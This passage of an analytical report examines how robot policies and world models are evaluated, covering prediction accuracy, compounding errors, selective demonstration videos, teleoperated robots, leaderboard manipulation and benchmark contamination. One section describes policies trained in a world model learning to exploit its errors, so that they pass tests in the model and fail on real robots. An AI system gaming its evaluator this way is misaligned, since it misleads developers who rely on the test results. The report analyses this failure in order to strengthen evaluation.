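The researchers also edited images of the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. The model correctly predicted that the toys would affect the strongest policy least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06. These results are encouraging, but the correlation is based on only four kinds of change.

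The edited scenes also exposed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the generated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved as predicted. They do not report how often such warnings were false, which a safety team would need to know before relying on them.

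*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) reported a stronger test of ranking. The team ran eight policies in its world model, using starting images from RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real robot trials in many places. An AI judge scored each of the 4,186 resulting 30-second videos from 0 to 5. The policies' scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.970. The whole experiment took 100 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

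These results are strong evidence that a world model can rank policies over a wide range of tasks. They are weaker evidence about any single task, because each policy's score averages more than 500 videos and many individual errors cancel out. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added trials. A hospital comparing two policies at lifting one kind of tray would not benefit from as much averaging. With eight policies, Viola's formula still allows a worst-case loss of about 30% of the scoring scale.

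Companies report similar figures for their own products. The video company Runway reports a correlation of 0.95 across eight policies in *accelerating robot policy evaluation* and calls its model a practical substitute for hardware tests. By the same formula, the loss could still be more than 60% of the scale, so a buyer would need the results for each policy before accepting Runway's claim.

### World Labs' robot simulations

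World Labs entered this field by buying the robotics company SceniX, a purchase it announced on 21 July (World Labs, 2026). A week later it published results from SceniX's "real-to-sim-to-real" engine in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). Unlike the video models above, the engine reconstructs one particular task as an interactive simulation. Engineers record the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations. The engine then combines several modelling techniques, chosen according to what matters for the task. To check a reconstruction, the engineers send the same commands to the simulated and real robots and compare what happens.

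World Labs compared versions of a policy on one task, in which a robot passes a cube from one arm to the other. It tested each version in 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials. The cube started inside the region used to train the policy in half of the trials and outside it in the other half. According to the company, the simulation ranked the versions in the same order as the real trials and showed similar areas of success and failure. The post presents these results in charts, but its text doesn't give a correlation, an MMRV or the number of policy versions, so a reader can't use Viola's formulas to work out how much a developer might lose by trusting the ranking.

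The design's strengths are its 100 physical trials per version, a substantial number, and its use of starting positions outside the training region, which are a harder test than familiar ones. However, a cube is rigid and has a simple shape. World Labs also shows cables, boxes and test tubes, and it reports that policies trained entirely in simulation worked for an hour without human help on five tasks. It doesn't publish a comparison of predicted and real success rates for those tasks. A customer who wants to simulate a soft cable therefore has a demonstration that training can work, but no measurement of how well the simulation predicts failures.

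### Simulators as the reference

Real trials are expensive, so many researchers compare their world model with a conventional simulator instead. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from 300 starting states, both in the LIBERO simulator and in two world models. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, and its predictions were within 7 percentage points of the simulator's results. The other model, an adapted version of Alibaba's Wan2.2, had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's results but underestimated the best policies. It predicted success rates of about 67%, 69% and 67% for three policies that scored 79%, 82% and 85% in the simulator, placing the best policy slightly below the other two.

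*BWM* (2026) compares six world models on the same five policies in the RoboTwin simulator. The correlations ranged from 0.483 for Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 to 0.986 for Ctrl-World. A buyer therefore can't assume that a good result for one world model applies to another. It may not even apply to the same model in a different test. On Guo and colleagues' real robot, Ctrl-World's correlation for task success was 0.832 by Viola's calculation, although that figure covers individual tasks and *BWM*'s covers averages.

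Agreement also depends on which policies are tested, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that moves the robot into unfamiliar positions. Policies with very different success rates are also easier to rank. A test on policies with success rates of 30%, 60% and 85% reveals little about whether the model could distinguish 82% from 85%, which is the choice a developer usually faces near the end of a project.

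Researchers can repeat each trial exactly in a simulator. But a world model that matches a simulator also matches the simulator's mistakes. If cups slide too easily in RoboTwin, a world model with realistic friction would lose points for correctly predicting how real cups move.

### Visual quality and success at the task

Another kind of test has an agent use the world model while doing a task. In *World-in-World* (2025), the agent proposes a plan, runs it in the model, revises it and then acts. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes its task. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) considers this harder than predicting a fixed sequence, because each prediction affects the next action. Across four tasks, *World-in-World* found large gaps between how good the models' videos looked and how well the agents did. Training the video generators further on suitable data improved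 the agents' results.

Ma and colleagues' results were more mixed. More than 100 teams submitted world models to a public competition. The researchers sampled 324,000 short segments generated by these models and joined them into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Human raters then gave each episode 2 or 3 points if the task ended as it had in reality and 0 or 1 if it did not, with the higher score in each pair going to better-looking videos.

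Measures of background stability were misleading, correlating at −0.45 with the human scores. A model that shows a motionless picture has a perfectly stable background but doesn't respond to any command. Other visual measures agreed well with the scores, and the stability of the main objects had a correlation of 0.88. Part of this agreement comes from the scoring, since raters gave an extra point for visual quality. A robot developer would learn more from seeing how well each measure predicted the outcome alone, without that point.

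### How errors build up

A small error rate becomes serious when a model has to make many predictions in a row. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one error is enough to spoil the rollout. The chance of getting through 200 steps without an error is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. To have a 90% chance over 200 steps, the model would need to be right about 99.95% of the time at each one.

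Real errors are not independent. If a model gets transparent objects wrong, it will make many errors in rollouts with a wine glass and few in rollouts with a mug. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in one rollout out of a hundred. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of rollouts succeed instead of 13%. Many errors are also harmless. For example, a cup that is one millimetre out of place usually still ends up in the box.

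One error can make the next more likely. Jeon and colleagues explain that developers usually train a video model on real frames, but in a rollout it has to continue from its own imperfect ones. Training it on its own frames too can reduce this mismatch, but it causes a different problem. Suppose the model has drawn a cup 1 cm too far to the left. If training then requires the next frame to match the real video, the model learns that the cup jumps to the right by itself. In a small test, models trained this way produced plausible videos but followed the robot's commands less closely. Jeon and colleagues therefore mix lightly altered frames with real ones during training.

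Ma and colleagues followed predictions for 40 seconds. General video models such as Wan and Cosmos often began well, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Adding a memory that kept the first frame available throughout improved the results over the whole period. Another approach is to predict more per step. Ctrl-World generates one second of movement at a time, so a 20-second rollout takes 20 steps rather than 300. If each step were 99% reliable, the 20-step rollout would have an 82% chance of avoiding any error, though a whole second is harder to predict than one frame.

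DeepMind's eight-second episodes don't establish how its model would perform on a two-minute task, such as packing a box. A developer can't extrapolate from the short episodes without knowing whether the model's errors are independent.

### Failed actions that appear to succeed

World models often show a robot completing a task that it would fail in reality. The most likely cause is that people who record demonstrations for training mostly record successes. In nearly every training video where a gripper closes near a cup, the cup then rises with it. A model can learn this pattern without learning that the fingers have to touch the cup. When a policy closes the gripper 1 cm short of the cup, the model may still show the cup rising.

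*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect with four policies on three two-armed tasks, using a simulator as the reference. A line fitted to an ordinary world model's results gives an apparent success rate of about 18% for a policy whose true rate is 10%, and about 91% for one whose true rate is 90%. The weakest policies were overrated most because they had the most failures for the model to turn into successes. Further training to make the video follow the robot's actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that two world models made the tasks too easy, but its comparison with real robots was small, covering three policies and three tasks with only five real trials of each combination.

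More recordings of failures should help. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) models failures directly, and its predicted success rates differed from real ones by only 2.4 points on average. But *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that such data are not enough, because current designs treat the robot's action as background information instead of the cause of what happens next.

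Ctrl-World and DeepMind's model instead underestimated success. About a fifth of the recordings used to train Ctrl-World were failures, which may have reduced the usual bias toward predicting success. Guo and colleagues also noticed that real robots often try again after a failed grasp, which their model sometimes missed. Scoring can also make success rates too low. If a cup vanishes from the video halfway through, a judge who can only answer yes or no records a failure, even if the policy did nothing wrong. Jeon and colleagues give partial scores for this reason.

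*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found both biases in an early version of WorldGym, which underestimated policies whose actions resembled its training data and overestimated those with unfamiliar actions. The model still ranked the paper's policies correctly, but the two biases together could mislead a developer comparing an old policy with a new one whose actions are less familiar. If the old policy succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 50%, the model might predict 55% and 65%.

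Opposite errors can also cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 real trials, and the model wrongly predicts failure in 15 of the successful trials and success in 15 of the failed ones. The predicted success rate is still 60%, although 30 of the 100 predictions are wrong. Researchers can detect this by comparing predicted and real outcomes trial by trial, as Ma and colleagues did.

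### Training and judging with the same model

Developers also use world models to train policies, and a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. The model from the beginning of the report predicts that each push moves the cup 3 cm, but the real cup slides 3.5 cm. If a developer uses this model to train a policy to move the cup as close as possible to the table's edge, 10 cm away, the policy learns to push three times, which leaves the simulated cup 1 cm from the edge. The policy succeeds every time the developer tests it in the same model, but on the real table the cup falls every time because three pushes move it 10.5 cm.

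If developers train and test a policy in the same world model, the test can't reveal an error that the training relied on. More trials in that model don't help. A better judge doesn't either, because if the model wrongly shows a cup standing on the table, the judge will still see a standing cup. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* warns that policies may learn to exploit such faults instead of learning useful skills. Training makes this more likely than chance would, because it rewards any action that works in the model, including actions that work only there.

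Guo and colleagues used Ctrl-World for training as well as testing. For each new task they generated 400 videos, and people selected the 25 to 50 that showed success. The researchers then trained π0.5 on the selected videos, and its success rate on unfamiliar instructions and objects rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Much of this improvement was in choosing the right object or folding a towel in the right direction, which a policy can learn from a world model even if the model's physics is imperfect. The researchers expect that Ctrl-World is not accurate enough to improve a policy's physical skill on instructions it already knows.

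A similar problem can arise even when the training and testing models are separate. Two video models that learned from the same recordings may both have seen very few wine glasses, and may make the same mistake about them. The policy may have learned from those recordings too. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes a system that generates the future images and the assessment of success together, so one error about a grasp could affect both.

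The reliable remedy is to do the final test on a real robot. *World-Gymnast* trains policies in a world model, then tests them both in WorldGym and on real arms through AutoEval, an automated testing service. World Labs uses its engine both to train and to evaluate policies, so the 100 real trials of each cube-handover policy are an essential part of its evidence. If a customer trains a policy in the engine for a different task, those trials won't show whether the simulation of that task has errors the policy has learned to exploit.

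### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

An outsider can repeat a comparison like these only with some of the seven disclosure items:

| Item | Needed to repeat the test? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, at least the inputs and outputs | Matching the policy's cameras and commands to the model |
| Weights | Yes, unless an interface accepts robot commands | Running other policies and scenes |
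| Test method | Yes | Using the same starting images, length, number of trials and scoring |
| Training data | No, but needed to interpret the result | Checking whether the test scenes or policies were in the training set |
| Compute | Helpful | Estimating the cost of thousands of rollouts |
| Intended use | Helpful | Choosing tasks and conditions that resemble the real job |
| Safety tests | No | Comparing dangerous failures with those the developer already knows about |

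The outsider also needs the policies, which may belong to a different company, and a suitable robot. Guo and colleagues made this fairly easy by using public policies, a public dataset and a common type of robot arm, and by printing the result for every policy and task. Ma and colleagues have released their code, models and data. Choromanski and colleagues used Google's own policies and its video model, Veo, and they say only that the robot recordings used to adapt Veo were a large-scale dataset. World Labs calls its engine proprietary.

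A developer that won't release its model's weights could still allow a fair test through an interface. An outside tester would supply the starting images and the robot's commands, and receive the predicted video. The tester should choose the scenes and keep the real outcomes secret until the developer has handed over its predictions, so that the developer can't tune the model to the answers or drop the tasks on which it did badly.

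## Robot demonstrations and real-world trials

A trial on a real robot doesn't depend on a world model's predictions being right, but the developer still decides which trials to show, often in short videos. A video of a robot pushing a cup across a table proves that it succeeded at least once, with that cup on that table. A buyer needs to know how often it would succeed with other cups and tables.

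### What a demonstration video leaves out

Viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before the one they see. If a robot succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97,

or 97%. Even a robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving the film crew a good take in ten, and a 95% chance in 60. An uncut recording of many attempts is much better evidence, because the 30% robot would get ten pushes in a row right only about six times in a million.

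A crew can also choose objects and positions that suit the robot. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured this effect while building a public testing service for robot policies. They had different people set up the same tasks for the same policies. Testers who had developed the policies got better results, partly because they moved a box towards positions where the robot had already succeeded. The researchers call this the "sweet-spot effect". In their experience, the measured success rate can vary from 0% to 100% with the same objects, task and policy.

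A company may also film a demonstration in the room where it trained the robot. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories, without training them for the tasks. None succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. The researchers then recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks, at the test site and with the same robot, and trained five policies on them. The best policy averaged 84% success on one type of robot arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. The tasks in the two tests differ, so training on site may not explain the whole gap. Still, a demonstration filmed in the training room resembles the second test, and a customer who uses the robot in a new kitchen may see success rates closer to those in the first.

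### Human control of 1X's Neo

A person may be remotely controlling the robot in a demonstration. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch. According to her account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling Neo, which nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo did none of the tasks in the test on its own.

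1X was open with Stern about the operator. Its website said that Neo works autonomously by default, and that customers can schedule a 1X employee to guide it through chores it doesn't know, which also helps it learn. That description is consistent with Stern's test if Neo knew very few chores at the time.

Stern's test still shows that Neo's hands and motors can fold a shirt, but it is no evidence that Neo's policy or any world model can.

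### Figure's robots at BMW

The humanoid robot company Figure and the carmaker BMW gave different accounts of how much work Figure's robots did. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, reported that according to a BMW spokesperson, only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina factory at any given time. The spokesperson said the robot practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours until some time in March, then began doing the same job during production.

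The two accounts could both be true, since the spokesperson would not say whether several robots were taking turns. But most readers would take "end-to-end operations" to mean much more than one robot practising one task after hours.

Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions. Temkin (2025) reports in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* that Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage of the BMW work. When an interviewer at a conference in June 2025 asked whether the project was a pilot or had commercial value, Adcock explained the technical benefits of having robots in a factory but gave no specifics.

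BMW has since described the project more favorably. Its press release, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, reports that the Figure 02 robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months in 2025. BMW has also started a project with the next model, Figure 03, which will sort parts for the assembly line. Figure 02 therefore did sustained production work, placing sheet-metal parts for welding as the spokesperson had described. But the release doesn't give the number of robots, misplaced parts or human interventions, so readers can't work out how often the robot fails.

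### What a sound trial needs

A sound trial limits how much people who want a good result can influence it. The researchers set the tasks and the criteria for success in advance and run the policies in random order. The evaluators don't know which policy is running, and they do enough runs that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) reports 1,800 real-world trials comparing large behaviour models with policies that had each learned only one task. Large behaviour models are policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks, in this case about 1,700 hours of them.

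For each starting scene, an evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Changes in light during the day therefore affected all the policies about equally. To reset the objects between runs, the evaluator matched the live camera picture to a transparent image of the intended scene. Other staff later rechecked about 27% of the real-world runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those.

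After further training on each task, the large behaviour models did better overall than the single-task policies. In setting a breakfast table, a large model further trained on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without further training, the large model did worse than the single-task policies on familiar real-world tasks under normal conditions.

The success rates are less informative than the comparison, because the team made the tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time. After the trials, the team also found an error in how it had prepared the training data. A promotional video would leave out some of the failures. In a simulated task, a large model had to turn a cup upside down, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot didn't move from its starting position.

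Toyota's evaluators ran each real-world task 50 times per policy under each set of conditions. Tests on real robots usually have 25 runs or fewer and almost never include confidence intervals, according to Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how little a small test can establish. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

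Eighteen successes in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97% for the true success rate. If the observed rate is still 90%, the interval narrows to about 79% to 96% with 50 runs and 85% to 93% with 200.

Comparing two policies is even harder. If one succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the other in 14, the difference may be due to chance. Two policies with the same true success rate of 80% would differ by at least that much in about one such test in six. A factory would need to see 299 pushes in a row without a drop to be 95% confident that a robot drops fewer than one cup in a hundred. These calculations also assume that the runs resemble the real job, so even 299 perfect pushes of a mug would be very little evidence of how the robot handles wine glasses.

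### Independent tests on real robots

*RoboArena*, the public leaderboard against which Jeon and colleagues checked their world model, relies on variety instead of fixed tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe how it works. An evaluator arranges any scene, writes an instruction and runs two unidentified policies one after the other from the same starting position. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress and chooses the better one. The simplest way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and estimates that

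P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

The researchers extended this formula to allow for the difficulty of each task.

In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities made 612 paired comparisons of seven robot policies. They also ran the other five policies on every task, and the researchers used all 4,284 runs to produce a reference ranking. The paired comparisons gave a ranking closer to this reference than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference comes from the same scenes and evaluators as its paired comparisons.

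In early June 2026 the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place on RoboArena, a robotics benchmark that Nvidia had helped build. Spirit AI scored 1,924, ahead of two Nvidia models with 1,881 and 1,763, according to Creative Collaboration's *Spirit AI beats Nvidia on RoboArena robotics benchmark* (2026). If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, as in chess, its 43-point lead over the better Nvidia model means winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

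Later that month Pertsch (2026), one of RoboArena's maintainers, reported evidence in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that someone had manipulated the results, and said the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. A robotics newsletter, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, reports that some teams, which it doesn't name, had volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned comparisons unfinished. Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking, as discarded takes can. For example, a policy that wins five comparisons and loses five has a win rate of 50%, but if evaluators abandon three of the losses, the rate rises to 71%. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons, and the newsletter lists Spirit's entry among those with low confidence.

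RoboChallenge has a different weakness because developers run their policies on their own computers and send commands over the internet to robots that it hosts. This lets companies keep their weights secret, but Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check which policy is running or whether a person is secretly helping. In the first results on RoboChallenge's 30 table-top tasks, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 42.7% of trials when the researchers had trained it for the tasks, while a generalist version trained by student volunteers succeeded in 17.7%. By February 2026 a model called DM0 had reached 37.3%, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. Wizwand lists it beside the 17.7% result for π0.5, so a reader who doesn't know about the 42.7% result could overestimate the progress.

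Nguyen and colleagues ran the most recent tests, from 17 September to 28 October 2026. They employed full-time operators and, in the tests without task training, compared pairs of unidentified systems 5,699 times. Three of the eight systems were general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and these were competitive with the specialised robot policies. But across all systems, the success rate was only 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

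The results after task training varied greatly from task to task. This table gives success rates over 25 trials on a Franka robot arm:

| Task | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 4% | 68% | 28% | 0% | 20% |
| Put a mug on a coaster | 12% | 100% | 56% | 0% | 48% |
| Open a drawer | 64% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a holder | 76% | 76% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
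| Put a towel in a basket | 56% | 96% | 100% | 80% | 36% |

LingBot-VLA v2's developer could film it opening the drawer 25 times in a row without discarding a take, and viewers would still not know that the same policy never got the marker into its holder.

A good result on one robot does not reliably carry over to another. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101, a cheap arm, with an average of 82%, but scored only 42% on the Franka. No policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot.

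Real and simulated results can differ widely on *RoboDojo*, a benchmark with both kinds of task. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes 180 real-world trials for each policy, ten on each of 18 tasks. In August, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reported that π0.5 succeeded in 17% of real trials and the other five policies in less than 5%, although π0.5 completed at least half the steps in 61% of its runs. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports an average success rate of 84% for its own system on a leaderboard dated 24 October, compared with 50% for the next best. These later trials used numbered random seeds, which suggests that they were simulated, so the rise from 17% to 84% is not good evidence of progress on real robots.

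### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, is one of the most popular benchmarks for robot policies. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found 79 papers reporting LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The best reported score is 98.6%, so the benchmark looks nearly solved.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven test conditions: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA policy, had an average success rate of 69.6% under these changes. It succeeded 93.3% of the time with new backgrounds, 56.4% with a different camera position and 31.9% with a different starting pose.

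Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a world action model, reports a success rate of 87.8% under the changed conditions and 98.2% under the original ones. With a different starting pose, the model succeeded 96.2% of the time. It still has trouble with new camera positions and major rearrangements of the objects, so a factory that mounts its cameras differently from the developer should test the model with those camera positions first.

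A lower success rate on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO doesn't prove that a policy memorised the original test. When Jiang and colleagues generated new starting positions for LIBERO with the original method, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. The policies had learned to handle LIBERO's narrow range of conditions, not just its particular starting positions.

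A policy that doesn't process language can also score highly on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that receives a number identifying each task instead of written instructions. It scored between 92% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and in three of them it came within one point of the best published result. The researchers also checked claims of new LIBERO records and, using only the published scores, could confirm that the improvement was statistically significant in 19.8% of cases.

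### Tracing the cause of a failure

When a robot fails a trial, the result alone doesn't show which part was at fault. Suppose a robot uses a world model to plan a 5 cm push of a cup, and the cup falls off the table. The world model may have wrongly predicted that the cup would stop in time. Or it may have predicted the fall correctly, and the policy chose the push anyway. Or the software may have made no mistake, and a worn joint caused the arm to push the cup 7 cm.

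Records of partial progress help show at which stage a policy fails. When Nguyen and colleagues tested policies on closing a laptop, G0.5 began to lower the lid in all 25 trials but failed to get it halfway down in 24. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 trials and fully closed in seven. These policies need different improvements, but the records don't show whether the cameras, the choice of movement or the grip caused the failures.

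Investigators can narrow down the cause of a failure by replacing one part at a time. In *RoboDojo*, people with more than 1,500 hours of teleoperation experience do the same tasks with the same equipment. If they succeed where a policy fails, the hardware can do the task and the fault is more likely in the software. To separate the world model from the policy, investigators also need the model's prediction for each push and a log of what the motors did, which developers seldom have to provide.

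Errors in the simulator may also distort the results of a simulated trial. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested five models in the RoboTwin simulator and on a real two-armed robot. RoboTwin ranked HyVLA first, but it came fourth on the robot. After the researchers corrected how the simulator handles contact between objects, the simulated ranking matched the real one. However, the real test was small, and HyVLA was only one success in 30 behind the third-place model.

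Success can be just as hard to attribute. Suppose the world model predicts that each push moves the cup 3 cm, when it really moves 3.5 cm. If the cup starts 10 cm from the edge, the model predicts that it will be 4 cm away after two pushes, which leaves room for a third. A policy that checks the camera before every push detects that only 3 cm remain and stops, so the cup stays on the table even though the world model was wrong about every push.

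## Company benchmarks when the training data are secret

World Labs published two benchmark comparisons when it launched Atlas on 1 September 2026, and Atlas won both. A benchmark tests every model on the same scenes, so a developer can't pick a convenient setting as it can when filming a demonstration. But the scores can mislead if the test scenes were in a model's training data, and World Labs has disclosed almost nothing about Atlas's training data.

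### The camera test

In the camera test, outside raters judged whether Atlas or a rival better followed the intended camera path. World Labs reports that they preferred Atlas in 75% of comparisons with MiniMax H3, 81% with Gemini Omni Flash, 86% with Happy Horse 1.1, 93% with FLUX 3 and 94% with Seedance 2.5.

These results are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the company doesn't report the number of votes. If the comparison with MiniMax H3 rested on only 20 votes, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 89%, which is still above half. (This assumes that the votes are independent. Twenty people judging the same two clips provide much less evidence than twenty people judging different ones.)

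The unequal inputs are a bigger problem. Atlas received exact camera geometry, while its rivals received a description in film terms such as "pan" (turn the camera) and "truck" (move it sideways). If the camera should move 2 metres to the left while turning 30 degrees to the right, Atlas gets both numbers, but a rival gets only the instruction to truck left while panning right. The rival can then lose the vote because its camera moves the wrong distance or turns by the wrong angle, even if the video is otherwise faultless.

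World Labs reports that Atlas's lead grew as the paths became more complex. Atlas may be better at keeping track of a 3D space, but the inputs could also explain the growing lead, because a description of three movements leaves more unspecified than a description of one. World Labs could separate the two explanations by giving the rival models that accept video a rough animation of the movement.

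The test does support the narrower claim that someone who wants a particular camera path is more likely to get it from Atlas than by describing it in words to one of these five models. That would matter to film directors and to engineers who need to simulate the view from a camera on a robot's body.

### The reconstruction test

The reconstruction test has correct answers. A model receives several photographs of a scene, with the position of the camera for each, and predicts where in space every pixel's point lies. The usual error measure is the average over all points of

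‖*p̂* − *p*‖ ÷ ‖*p*‖,

where *p* is the point's real position, measured from a reference camera, and *p̂* is the predicted position. World Labs multiplies the result by 1,000. Atlas's average error over seven public datasets was 25.3, and the best of five specialised open-source models, the runner-up, averaged 28.7. For a cup one metre from the camera, these errors would be about 2.5 cm and 2.9 cm.

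World Labs could not have used this method to score RTFM, a model it announced in October 2025. Rubloff explains in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that RTFM generated each frame directly from earlier frames and had no explicit geometry.

The next table breaks down the averages by dataset. Its last column gives the lowest error on each dataset among the five baselines, the models World Labs used for comparison.

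| Dataset | Contents | Atlas | Runner-up | Difference | Best baseline on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| ETH3D | Buildings, rooms and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 18.7 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| KITTI | Streets filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 0.2 | 60.2 |
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| 7-Scenes | Rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 | 1.5 | 39.3 |
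| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 40.2 |
| ScanNet | Rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 3.4 | 26.7 |

The differences between Atlas and the runner-up add up to 23.7 points across the seven datasets, and ETH3D and NRGBD account for 16.2 of those points. On the other five datasets, Atlas averages 32.2 and the runner-up averages 33.7. The two models tie on Tanks and Temples, where another baseline beats both.

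That other baseline also comes fairly close to Atlas on ETH3D and NRGBD, with errors of 11.4 and 10.5. Much of Atlas's lead over the runner-up on these two datasets is therefore due to the runner-up's weakness. The other baseline has a worse overall average, 36.4, mainly because of large errors on KITTI and ScanNet. Picking the best baseline for each dataset would give an average error of 26.7, only 1.4 points above Atlas.

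A plain average of errors can also understate a lead, because datasets with large errors count most. Atlas's average error is 12% lower than the runner-up's, but its average percentage reduction is 21% when each dataset counts equally.

Because World Labs ran all the baselines itself, the results are good evidence that Atlas is among the best models at reconstructing scenes like these, which is impressive for a model that also generates video. But World Labs doesn't report the number of scenes or a margin of error, so the differences of 0.2 on KITTI and 1.5 on 7-Scenes may be noise.

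A factory also can't use the average to predict the error in its own building. Atlas's error in rooms alone ranges from 6.5 on NRGBD to 37.8 on 7-Scenes, or from 6.5 mm to 3.8 cm at a distance of one metre. Some of the 7-Scenes error may come from the dataset, whose creators measured depth with a consumer depth camera. An error of 3.8 cm could make it impossible to tell whether a cup is standing safely on the table, while 6.5 mm would usually be accurate enough.

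### How leaked test scenes change a score

Contamination means that the training data include test items or close copies of them. KITTI and DTU, for example, have been online for more than a decade, so a developer that collects images on a large scale may pick them up without noticing. A model can then do well on those scenes partly by recalling them.

If a share *c* of the test scenes leaked, and the model's error is *L* on the leaked scenes and *N* on new ones, then

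reported error = *c* × *L* + (1 − *c*) × *N*.

The following numbers are hypothetical and don't describe Atlas or any other real model. If 20% of the scenes leaked, with an error of 10 on those and 30 on the rest, the reported error is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26.

A buyer who uses the model in a new building should expect an error of 30. A rival model with no leaked scenes and an error of 28 everywhere would do better in that building, but the benchmark would rank it second. With these errors, any leak above 10% would reverse the ranking.

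A leak doesn't always have such a large effect. A model that trains on millions of scenes may retain very little about each one, so *L* could be close to *N*. An outsider also can't detect a leak from the pattern of scores. Atlas's lead over the runner-up is largest on two datasets, but a model that was better at those kinds of scene without a leak would have the same pattern.

### The retrained version of VGGT-Ω

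The recent history of VGGT-Ω, a reconstruction model from Oxford University and Meta, shows how developers can deal with a doubtful benchmark result when they have published enough about a model. VGGT-Ω is apparently one of the five baselines in World Labs' test. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that reconstruction improves steadily as the model and its training data grow.

The project's repository, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), dates the original weights to May 2026. On 8 September the team released new weights from an additional training run, partly to address "a potential concern with the original checkpoint" (saved set of weights). It asked researchers to use them for future comparisons on the paper's benchmarks. The team now labels the original "no benchmarking" but still recommends it for ordinary photographs and videos.

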